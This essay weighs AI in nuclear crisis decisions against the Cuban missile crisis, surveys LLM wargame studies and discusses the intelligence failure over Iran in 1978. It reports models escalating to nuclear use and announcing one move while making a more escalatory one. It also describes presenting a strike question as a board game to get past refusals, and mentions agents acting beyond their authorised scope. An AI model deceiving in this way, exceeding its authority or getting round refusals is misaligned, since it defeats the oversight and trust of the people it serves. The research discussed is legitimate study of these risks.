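The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people can't consider every option and consequence, a limit he called bounded rationality. Instead they "satisfice", searching until they find an option that seems good enough. This describes the first hours of 16 October rather well, since an air strike was the first plan that seemed to solve the problem. But Simon, also an AI pioneer, knew that computers have limits too. Any real machine would have to stop searching at some point, and in a missile crisis it might have only a few minutes.

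Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, deals with risk. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the way things are now, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. They also tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. In the version Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a loss of *x* feels like

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

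Suppose a leader can either accept a certain loss of 10 or take a gamble with equal chances of losing 21 and losing nothing. The gamble is worse on average, with an expected loss of 10.5. But to the leader, the certain loss feels like −17.1 and the gamble like −16.4 (half the felt value of losing 21), so the leader gambles. A fully rational machine that counted every unit of loss equally would accept the loss of 10.

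In 1962 both leaders could see themselves as facing a loss. Kennedy's reference point was a Cuba without missiles. Once Khrushchev had sent them, withdrawing them would have felt like a loss to him too. Prospect theory therefore suggests that both would take more risk than was sensible, which weakens the case for human judgement. But researchers can usually choose a reference point that fits what a leader did, so they can explain the crisis with the theory more easily than they could have predicted it.

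The political scientist Rose McDermott, interviewed in Texas National Security Review's *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI* (2026), stresses that most people show such biases most of the time and that their errors are systematic. Random errors among a dozen advisers might partly cancel out, but if the advisers all lean the same way, adding more doesn't help much. An AI adviser could help by leaning a different way, but *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* warns that AI may make several of these biases worse.

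One weakness of compassion is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each additional victim as the number of victims grows. A leader may feel that 100 million deaths are only a little worse than 10 million, whereas a machine that added up lives would count them as ten times worse. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, nevertheless expect current AI to amplify human blind spots in a crisis, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. Their concern is with machines that advise people, whose feelings would still influence the decision.

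In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new information to what they already believe and see the other side's actions as more planned and centrally controlled than they are. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. This looked like a deliberate escalation by Moscow, but Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to attack the responsible missile site if this happened, but Kennedy held back.

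A machine would have made Jervis's error if its designers had modelled the Soviet Union as a single decision-maker. Katzenstein, of Cornell University, argues that the leaders' rationality or fear cannot fully explain the crisis, because decisions were spread across many layers of both armed forces and organisations could malfunction. If the designers had included an officer acting alone among the machine's possible explanations, it would have had a reason to wait before retaliating.

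In *Emotional Choices* (2018), Robin Markwica examined how fear, anger, hope, pride and humiliation affected Khrushchev in 1962 and the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein in 1990–91, as each decided whether to give in to American threats. Fear can make a leader back down, while humiliation can make the same leader resist even when the consequences are severe. This helps explain why a seemingly overwhelming threat may fail. The explanation is hard to test because historians have to infer private feelings from letters, speeches and witnesses' memories.

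### The case for human error

Nathan Orlando argues that human imperfection prevents nuclear war. His article, *Salvific User Error: A Classical Take on AI and Nuclear Deterrence*, appeared in 2026 in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. According to RTVI's summary, he holds that doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable. He draws on Schelling and the strategist Bernard Brodie to argue that deterrence needs time, communication and a willingness to think again, all of which he connects with human involvement. He would allow AI in data analysis and intelligence work but not in launch decisions.

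Orlando is surely right that a crisis is safer if the people in charge can doubt their instructions. But he treats departing from procedure as if it were departing from reason. It was logical for Petrov to doubt that a real attack would involve only five missiles, and for Kennedy to have doubts about a strike that would leave some missiles standing. Orlando also argues that AI lacks the causal understanding needed in new situations, citing the failure of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to explain its own reasoning. That failure is weak evidence about what later systems can do, and no evidence about a fully rational machine.

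Like Lowther and McGiffin, Orlando thinks that the prospect of automatic retaliation would discourage attackers. Yet he concludes that nuclear powers would gain no security from giving AI a part in launch decisions. The two claims are consistent only if suspecting automation is enough to deter attackers, in which case a government could bluff and leave launch decisions to hesitant humans.

In a more careful version of this argument, Brookings says that an AI system trained on the American doctrine of 1962 might have recommended destroying the Soviet missiles in Cuba, because Washington regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers and no sensor could prove that the warheads were absent. Kennedy was more cautious because he had seen combat in the Second World War and had watched the bureaucracy bungle the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba by CIA-backed exiles.

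A second case from the same article is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. NATO forces loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft, and Soviet forces, who could not tell they were dummies, began preparing real ones. Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general, realised that the Soviet side was reacting to the exercise and advised against a matching alert. He seems to have understood how NATO looked from Moscow. A system trained on standard procedures would probably have recommended at least an alert. Historians still argue about how close this came to war.

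These examples are good evidence against a machine that has learned only doctrine, but weaker evidence against one that reasons well. The Bay of Pigs gave Kennedy a reason to distrust confident military plans, and a machine could have lowered its estimates of their success for the same reason. Brookings concedes that very good AI might have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people would have.

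### The same leaders made the crisis

Kennedy and Khrushchev, who are credited with ending the Cuban missile crisis, also helped cause it. Kennedy had backed the 1961 invasion of Cuba and approved a sabotage campaign against the country, which gave Khrushchev reason to expect another attack. Khrushchev gambled that he could install dozens of missiles there before anyone noticed. When Kennedy publicly warned against offensive missiles in Cuba in September 1962, they were already on their way, and he apparently did not expect to have to act on his warning.

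They were also lucky. On 27 October, besides the incidents over Cuba and aboard B-59, an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces might have mistaken it for a bomber. According to Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war during the crisis somewhere between one in three and even. If it was one in three, the same decisions would have ended peacefully two times out of three and given the leaders a reputation for wisdom.

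McNamara came to a similar view. By the 1980s he was challenging the whole notion of crisis management, according to a historical essay in the CWIHP Bulletin (2024). At a 1992 conference in Havana, he heard that Soviet tactical warheads had been in Cuba during the crisis. In Errol Morris's film *The Fog of War* (2003), he said that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational, yet had come very close to destroying their societies. He thought luck had prevented it.

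This verdict undermines both the belief that human wisdom can be relied on and the belief that rationality would be enough. By "rational", McNamara seems to have meant sane and able to connect means with ends, a much lower standard than the fully rational machine has to meet. That machine would have avoided Castro's rage and Kennedy's forgetting about Turkey. But it would not have known about the warheads, and a junior officer could still have fired at an aircraft without permission.

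### Emotion, reasoning and understanding

People who argue about cold machines often treat a lack of emotion, correct reasoning and an understanding of the opponent as the same thing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the three often did not occur together.

| | Emotional state | Reasoning | View of the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA estimators, September | Calm | Sensible, given past Soviet behaviour | Wrong about Khrushchev |
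| Castro, 27 October | Rattled | Treated nuclear war as a form of self-defence | Wrong about what Khrushchev would accept |
| Savitsky, 27 October | Furious | Jumped to a conclusion, then reconsidered | Took signals for an attack |
| Thompson, 18–27 October | Apparently calm | Sound | Largely right |

An idealised machine reasons perfectly by definition, but real machines may or may not reason better than a tired president.

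There is also no obvious reason why a machine must misunderstand opponents. Erskine and Miller object that LLMs only appear to deliberate and exercise judgement, and they worry that leaders who believe in the appearance will hand over responsibility. That is a serious worry about leaders, but a president deciding whether Khrushchev will accept a promise not to invade needs an accurate prediction, whether or not the adviser understands Khrushchev as Thompson did. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* describes a simulation in which the models did at least attempt deception and remember what their opponents had done.

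In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (2024), Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders work out an adversary's possible motives, including fear. On 16 October 1962, such a system might have identified both the US missiles in Turkey and the Bay of Pigs invasion as possible reasons for Khrushchev to want missiles in Cuba. They think AI should complement human judgement, not replace it, because it can interpret data but can't experience fear or trust, as Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* reports.

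In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, Johnson is more pessimistic about using machines to describe an enemy's intentions. War games and similar exercises force planners to face uncertainty, but a machine's detailed story about what the enemy will do next may make one future seem more likely than it is. The risk is real, but it depends on how people use the system. For example, a program that had to give the three best innocent explanations for every hostile one would have been useful when the U-2 was shot down.

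Emotion is the only one of the three that a machine may have to lack. In people, it seems to help with decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes who felt little and made disastrous choices, although their intelligence was intact. A machine may not need feelings to choose well, however. Fear made Kennedy treat nuclear war as terrible and keep looking for other options, and designers could get similar behaviour by giving war a very low value and making the machine search for longer. But they would have to set that value correctly, which nobody has to do for a frightened person.

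A leader's fear can also reassure an opponent. On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, emotional letter comparing the crisis to a knotted rope that the two of them would pull too tight for either to untie. Kennedy had some reason to believe that Khrushchev dreaded war, because Khrushchev and his family would have been among the victims. A machine could write the same letter, but it would have no family at risk. This would hardly matter if the machine were only drafting for Khrushchev, but if it had the authority to launch, Kennedy would have had to judge its intentions from its code, which Moscow would never have shown him.

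## How do today's AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

In simulated crises, large language models (LLMs) often threaten to use nuclear weapons and sometimes use them, but how often they do so depends heavily on the design of the test. One model, GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in one experiment and in more than 90 per cent in another. These experiments suggest that a model's recommendation in a real crisis could change for reasons that have nothing to do with the enemy, so they can't be used to predict what it would recommend.

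### The first experiments

Most later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). Elbaum and Panter describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). In each simulation, a single LLM played eight countries, each with its own history and aims, over 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to launching a nuclear attack, and another LLM worked out the consequences. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and started each simulation from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

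All five models escalated at the start, and none calmed the crisis later. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but most models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons, with no predictable pattern. The average scores can be misleading because peace talks counted as −2 and nuclear escalation as 60. It took 30 rounds of peace talks to cancel out one nuclear escalation, so a few extreme runs could dominate an average.

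In *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts (107 in the paper's first version, 214 in a later one) played the game, and LLMs then simulated their decisions. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether a model would be quicker than a person to use a nuclear weapon.

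Developers have long since replaced all these models. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, and got results similar to Rivera's.

### Three models in 21 crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, reports a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played as two fictional superpowers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had far more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

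On each turn, both models went through the same steps without seeing the other's current move.

1. Assess the situation, including whether the opponent's past actions had matched its announcements.
2. Predict the opponent's next action.
3. Announce an intention, then choose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000, but gave the models only descriptions in words. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels. Each percentage is based on 14 appearances, counting a model's game against itself as two.

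| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | "Tactical use" (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The study's most widely reported figure, 95 per cent (20 of 21 games), is for mutual nuclear signalling, meaning that both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) instead reported that the models had used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all the simulations. The press is only partly to blame for the confusion, because King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also quotes Payne as giving 95 per cent for tactical nuclear use, and the paper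 itself gives the same figure.

The 95 per cent figure for nuclear use appears to count every game in which a model reached level 450 or higher. But two of the actions above that level, at 850 and 950, are threats against the enemy's cities, which a model could make without firing anything. If the count works this way, 95 per cent is an upper limit on the share of games with nuclear use. In the one game that stayed below 450, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

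All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which its intelligence agencies had warned of an imminent enemy attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's accident rule escalated its choice. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in the other. Under the rule, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing any choice at 125 or above with an action one to three steps higher.

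I think this only partly excuses GPT-5.2. The final warning (950) is one step below all-out war, so any accident at that level causes all-out war. By choosing it, the model ran a 5 to 15 per cent risk of all-out war, whether or not its reasoning accounted for accidents. That is a large risk for what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Small risks also add up over a long crisis. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, 20 of them have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of Payne's games.

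### Concessions and deadlines

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. Losing models did sometimes reduce the violence. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

The rules help to explain this. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. A game could end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or a count of territory when time ran out, but not in a negotiated settlement. A side that made a concession while the other kept fighting would have lost territory. Even a deal like the secret trade of 1962, which both leaders could accept, wouldn't have counted as a success for either player.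 The models weren't given the numbers attached to the actions, but they could learn from which side was gaining territory.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed dramatically when a scenario had a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its most escalatory action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Appearances in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |

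In one scenario, two countries competed for rare minerals, and whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had held back for most of 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the next turn. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war.

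The strike over the minerals made sense within the game. When there is no next turn, the enemy can't retaliate, so a player that cares only about territory has no reason to hold back. Real crises don't stop when a deadline passes, so this part of the result probably exaggerates the danger.

The comparison is also flawed, as Payne acknowledges, because the scenarios with deadlines had different storylines from those without, and something else in the stories could have caused the change. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 chose to de-escalate. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures. An effect of deadlines would be worrying because a missile warning leaves only minutes to decide. A model could pass many tests without time pressure and still behave very differently during a real warning.

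### Announcements, threats and forecasts

Comparing each model's announcements with its actions shows how far an opponent could have trusted it. Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when its actions were below 200 on the scale. Between 200 and 500, which runs from a nuclear demonstration to a first tactical strike, it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude in the early turns would have been badly prepared for the later ones. Gemini kept to its announcements only half the time overall, and it went beyond them at both low and high levels.

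Payne calls Claude's pattern a deliberate strategy. Some of the models' written reasoning describes misleading the opponent, but the game's format also encouraged deception by requiring a separate announcement and action. It would hardly matter to the opposing country whether the model had intended to deceive.

Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 cases out of 28) in another. This fits poorly with the idea that a believable threat makes the other side back down. When Claude played against Claude, both sides rated each other's threats as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. But the models were playing for territory, and nobody would die if they refused to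 back down, so the result is weak evidence about whether nuclear threats deter people.

Claude was the best forecaster, missing its opponent's actual action by 85 points on average, but it misjudged GPT-5.2 at a critical moment. Claude was close to winning one turn before a deadline and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. All of Claude's evidence came from turns on which GPT-5.2 still had time to recover, so none of it showed how GPT-5.2 would behave when that time ran out. A machine that predicts a foreign leader's actions from past crises would face the same difficulty.

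### Does the escalation come from the models or the games?

The briefings in Payne's tournament strongly encouraged escalation. In one scenario, allies would desert a leader who backed down. The briefing for another included the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and a call for decisive nuclear action. A model that strikes first after reading this may simply be following instructions. Gemini's reasoning included using its "intuitive with bravado" style to keep the enemy guessing, but the quoted words came from the profile of the leader it was playing.

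In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected AI players to escalate, but at first they didn't. The game was a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

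League and Dawson suspect that the escalation in earlier studies came from the objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They admit that a few runs can't prove this, and that their game differed from Payne's in its objectives and in its free choice of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the objectives and the choice of moves separately.

Their suspicion fits their own results, because the big change came when they gave Red an objective. But the choice of model clearly mattered too. In the same alliance scenario, under the same rules, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond signalling.

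The finding is also less reassuring than it sounds. A government that asked an LLM for advice would give it an objective, and "settle this dispute on our terms" is an ordinary one. If a sentence like that is enough to make an otherwise cautious LLM recommend nuclear strikes, ministers would need to know before a crisis.

Panda and Reddie (2026) make a more basic criticism in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure. Organisers watch how officials reason and ask them afterwards why they made their choices. A game between LLMs has no people in it, so it can teach us about LLMs but not about how leaders would fight a nuclear war.

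They also suggest that the models escalate because LLMs learn from published writing, which on nuclear strategy is largely about threats and resolve. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while records of the private meetings where officials express doubts rarely become training data. A result from 2024 supports this explanation. The most escalatory of Rivera's models was GPT-4-Base, the only one that hadn't gone through the later stage of training in which developers reward answers that people prefer, so it was the closest to the raw text. Payne likewise suspects that this later training made GPT-5.2 more restrained, though a deadline could overcome that restraint.

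Panda and Reddie are right that these games don't show what Kennedy would have done. But someone deciding whether to let an LLM advise a president needs to know how LLMs behave. League and Dawson similarly reply that wargames should study whoever makes the decisions, which in future may be people and AI systems working together.

### The same question, five times

The largest test avoids some of these problems because it has no winner. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The rest covered arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another country tries to build them. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt to eight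 American and Chinese models five times, shuffling the answer choices each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

In the crisis scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

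Choosing at random would have produced a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time. The models chose one 8 to 23 per cent of the time, so they all avoided the nuclear options to some extent. It is hard to say whether 8 to 23 per cent is a lot, because the researchers didn't put the scenarios to people. Experts might have chosen a nuclear threat more often than the models, or almost never.

The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, although nothing changed between runs except the order of the options. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a particular crisis, an aide who asks once will probably never learn that it might. Asking five times raises the chance of seeing that recommendation at least once to 67 per cent.

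Taking the majority of five answers would cut the chance of recommending the threat from 20 to about 6 per cent, but it wouldn't correct a leaning that all the answers share. A consistent model also isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in a crisis, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of prompts. It chose not to escalate more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other.

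The models' recommendations varied greatly with the country they were advising. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the recommendations to North Korea, 20 per cent of those to Pakistan and about 10 per cent of those to the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this variation may be reasonable. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Even so, I would worry about using such a model to predict what North Korea will do. If it associates the country's name with nuclear threats, it may predict one regardless of the evidence from the current crisis.

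How a scenario was framed mattered less. In some versions, Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no clear effect on the other five models.

Multiple-choice questions also differ from real advice because they don't let a model suggest consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers reran a small sample with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. The alternatives they proposed usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, so the list doesn't seem to have forced the models into nuclear threats.

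### Thinking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's advice on launching a nuclear strike. In the test, two fictional countries compete for a resource in a game, and the model advises the only one with nuclear weapons on the final move. Launching wins the game and destroys the other country, which can't retaliate. The prompt says that the leadership expects to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

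The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

| Position of the model's side | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

A softer translation could have caused this, so Touchent ran another test on the easily winning position, keeping the prompt in English and telling the model which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The language of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. The Japanese reasoning often included moral costs and millions of lives, which were not mentioned in the prompt.

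In the same test, Sonnet's recommendations also changed with an instruction that no one would expect to affect them. When the question was in English and the prompt gave no instruction about language, Sonnet recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs. When it was told to do all its reasoning in English, that rose to 93 per cent.

The effect of Japanese appeared only in the three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent's description of launching as always the best move in the game is true only if the lives of the other country's people are worth nothing. The prompt left those lives out, and a model that declined to launch may have been taking them into account anyway.

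The game was also deliberately unlike a real request for advice. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the final version presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. The high launch rates therefore describe how models play a game with no real deaths. They still matter because anyone who wanted to get round a model's refusal, including a frustrated military planner, could present the question the same way.

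### Making models less escalatory

If small changes in wording can make a model more aggressive, other changes should be able to make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this by repeating part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to be hard to restrain because its developers had given it little safety training. They made two kinds of change, neither of which requires technical skill.

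One change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and the other was to add a short instruction. The table gives the average escalation score per country over ten simulations.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
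| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Instructing the models to consider de-escalation reduced nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per country in each simulation to zero, but adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation barely helped. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security work are premature.

Their results show that a model's escalation rate isn't fixed. They also cast some doubt on the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found, because that test ran every model at temperature 1, and a lower setting would probably have made the answers more consistent. But I don't think the results justify the conclusion about restrictions. They come from one small model, and the study measured only how much the countries escalated, not whether they achieved anything. A model that gave in to every demand would have had an excellent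 score. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 mostly avoided escalation and lost every game against the other models because they exploited its restraint.

An instruction is also easy to change. Whoever writes the prompt could ask the model to consider de-escalation or tell it that the leadership expects to win.

### One model, four results

The same version of GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves.

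| Test | Conditions | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single question with no winner | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against an enemy that can retaliate | Reached 450 or more in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Territory at the deadline decides the winner | Reached 450 or more in 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | A final move, with an instruction to win and no possible retaliation | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on position and language |

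The percentages measure somewhat different things, but that doesn't explain such large differences. A journalist could use the last two rows to write a misleading headline about bloodthirsty AI, or the first row to write an equally misleading one about peaceful AI. None of these tests supports the claim that LLMs are more warlike than human leaders, because only Lamparth's study compared LLMs directly with people, and it left out nuclear weapons.

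The evidence that LLMs are unreliable advisers is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any one set of rules. Models gave different answers to the same question, and their answers also changed with the language they reasoned in or the addition of a sentence about winning. The added sentence might count as a new goal, but the language of reasoning doesn't affect what a launch would do. A fully rational machine would therefore recommend the same act in English and Japanese, unless two acts were equally good. The tested models don't yet approximate such a machine, so arguments about what it would do in a crisis are weak evidence of what they would do.

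All these models are older than the leading systems of late 2026. The Claude model in Payne's tournament, for example, dates from May 2025. Newer models may be more consistent or better at spotting a leading question, but no published test described here shows that they are. Researchers have also begun to put people and models in the same game. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about defending the Arctic in which people played NATO members and an AI system played Russia. It concludes that the AI could remain a convincing opponent and put real pressure on the human players. Such a system is useful for training officials, but the result doesn't show that Russia would behave the same way.

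In all of these experiments, the model only made choices, which other software or people then carried out. AI agents, which take actions on computers by themselves, can also do things they weren't authorised to do. In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on an incident in which its agents had acted outside their authorised scope. The incident didn't involve nuclear weapons, but it is directly relevant to delegating nuclear decisions to machines. Lowther and McGiffin's automated system, for example, is supposed to carry out only responses that the president has already approved. That safeguard works only if the system stays within its instructions, and testing which option it prefers can't show whether it will.

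## Can a machine tell the political actors in a revolution apart?

In a revolution, it is often hardest to find out who the opponent is, whereas each model in the simulated nuclear crises had this information from the start. Current software can sort news reports by who did what to whom, but it makes many mistakes on the finer distinctions, and people must first identify the actors for it. American officials faced the harder problem in Iran in 1978, when they misjudged Ayatollah Khomeini and the moderates around him. Software that processed every report might have caught some of the evidence they overlooked, but it could not have detected what nobody had reported or what the revolutionaries had not yet decided.

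### Why a revolution is harder to read than a missile

A foreign ministry watching a revolution has to work out who belongs to which group, what each group wants, who takes orders from whom, and who would govern if the regime fell.

Political actors in a revolution are harder to classify than missiles, because the two sides dispute what to call them and they can change allegiance. A government may call a crowd "rioters" in its newspaper while the opposition calls the same crowd "the people" in its leaflets. Leaders have good reasons to be vague about their aims, because a precise programme would drive away some of their supporters, and ordinary people may hide their views until it is safe to show them. Even a correct classification can go out of date within weeks, since alliances form and break and soldiers may stop obeying their officers.

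It is hard to train a program to tell these actors apart. Historians still argue about what the participants in some revolutions wanted, so the program has few agreed answers to learn from. By contrast, engineers can label a missile warning and use it for training, because an hour later everyone knows whether it was real.

### What American officials knew about Iran

Khomeini, a cleric in exile since 1964, led the revolution that overthrew the Shah of Iran in February 1979. Open Briefing quotes a CIA assessment from August 1978 that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation". A month later, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah would probably stay in power for another ten years. Ray Takeyh quotes the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, admitting that the agency had not foreseen that Khomeini, at 78, would unite the opposition into "one huge volcano".

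The best record of what went wrong is the CIA's *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (1979), a declassified review of the agency's analysts. Jervis, the scholar of misperception, worked on it and later published it in his book *Why Intelligence Fails*. The review found many scattered facts whose importance the analysts had missed, but no large body of data that they had ignored.

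Merchants closed the bazaars for long periods in 1978. The CIA reported in its daily bulletin in May that this had not happened for over a decade, but never mentioned it there again. The American embassy suspected that protesters had forced some of the merchants to close. The closures were bad news for the Shah either way, because the opposition either had wide support or was strong enough to coerce merchants without the government intervening. It was also bad news for him that people kept demonstrating after many had died, and that his own party had trouble filling rallies in his support.

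The analysts also wrongly assumed that students and the middle class would never join Khomeini's movement, which they saw as a religious protest against modernisation. The embassy reported that a newspaper's attack on Khomeini had set off riots in the city of Qom in January 1978, but the CIA went on describing them as protests against modernisation. Khomeini spent much of his time attacking the gap between rich and poor and the Shah's dependence on the United States, and plenty of secular Iranians agreed with him about both. The CIA had the text of a recorded speech in which he said that the Americans had turned Iran into a colony, but none of its analysis in 1978 mentioned nationalism. The analysts knew that Washington didn't control the Shah, and found it hard to put themselves in the place of people who thought it did.

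Other facts existed, but nobody had collected them. The CIA didn't know whether Khomeini had a network inside Iran, how his support compared with that of moderate clerics such as Ayatollah Shariat-Madari, or what preachers were telling their congregations. Its senior political analyst on Iran had repeatedly asked for more information about religion. A machine with access to all the agency's files would have lacked this information too.

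Some evidence about Khomeini's aims had been in print for years. In lectures in 1970, later published as *Islamic Government*, he argued that clerics should rule. In interviews in France in late 1978, he said that he would not hold office. A program given both the lectures and the interviews would still have had to determine which was the better guide to his aims. The interviews were weak evidence, because a leader who needed the support of liberals had a reason to say this whether or not he meant it.

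### Would the opposition split?

Most of the analysts expected the opposition to split, and the Shah was trying to split it by making a deal with the moderate clerics. The CIA review points out that almost nothing could have weakened this expectation before it was too late, because a united movement may always split later.

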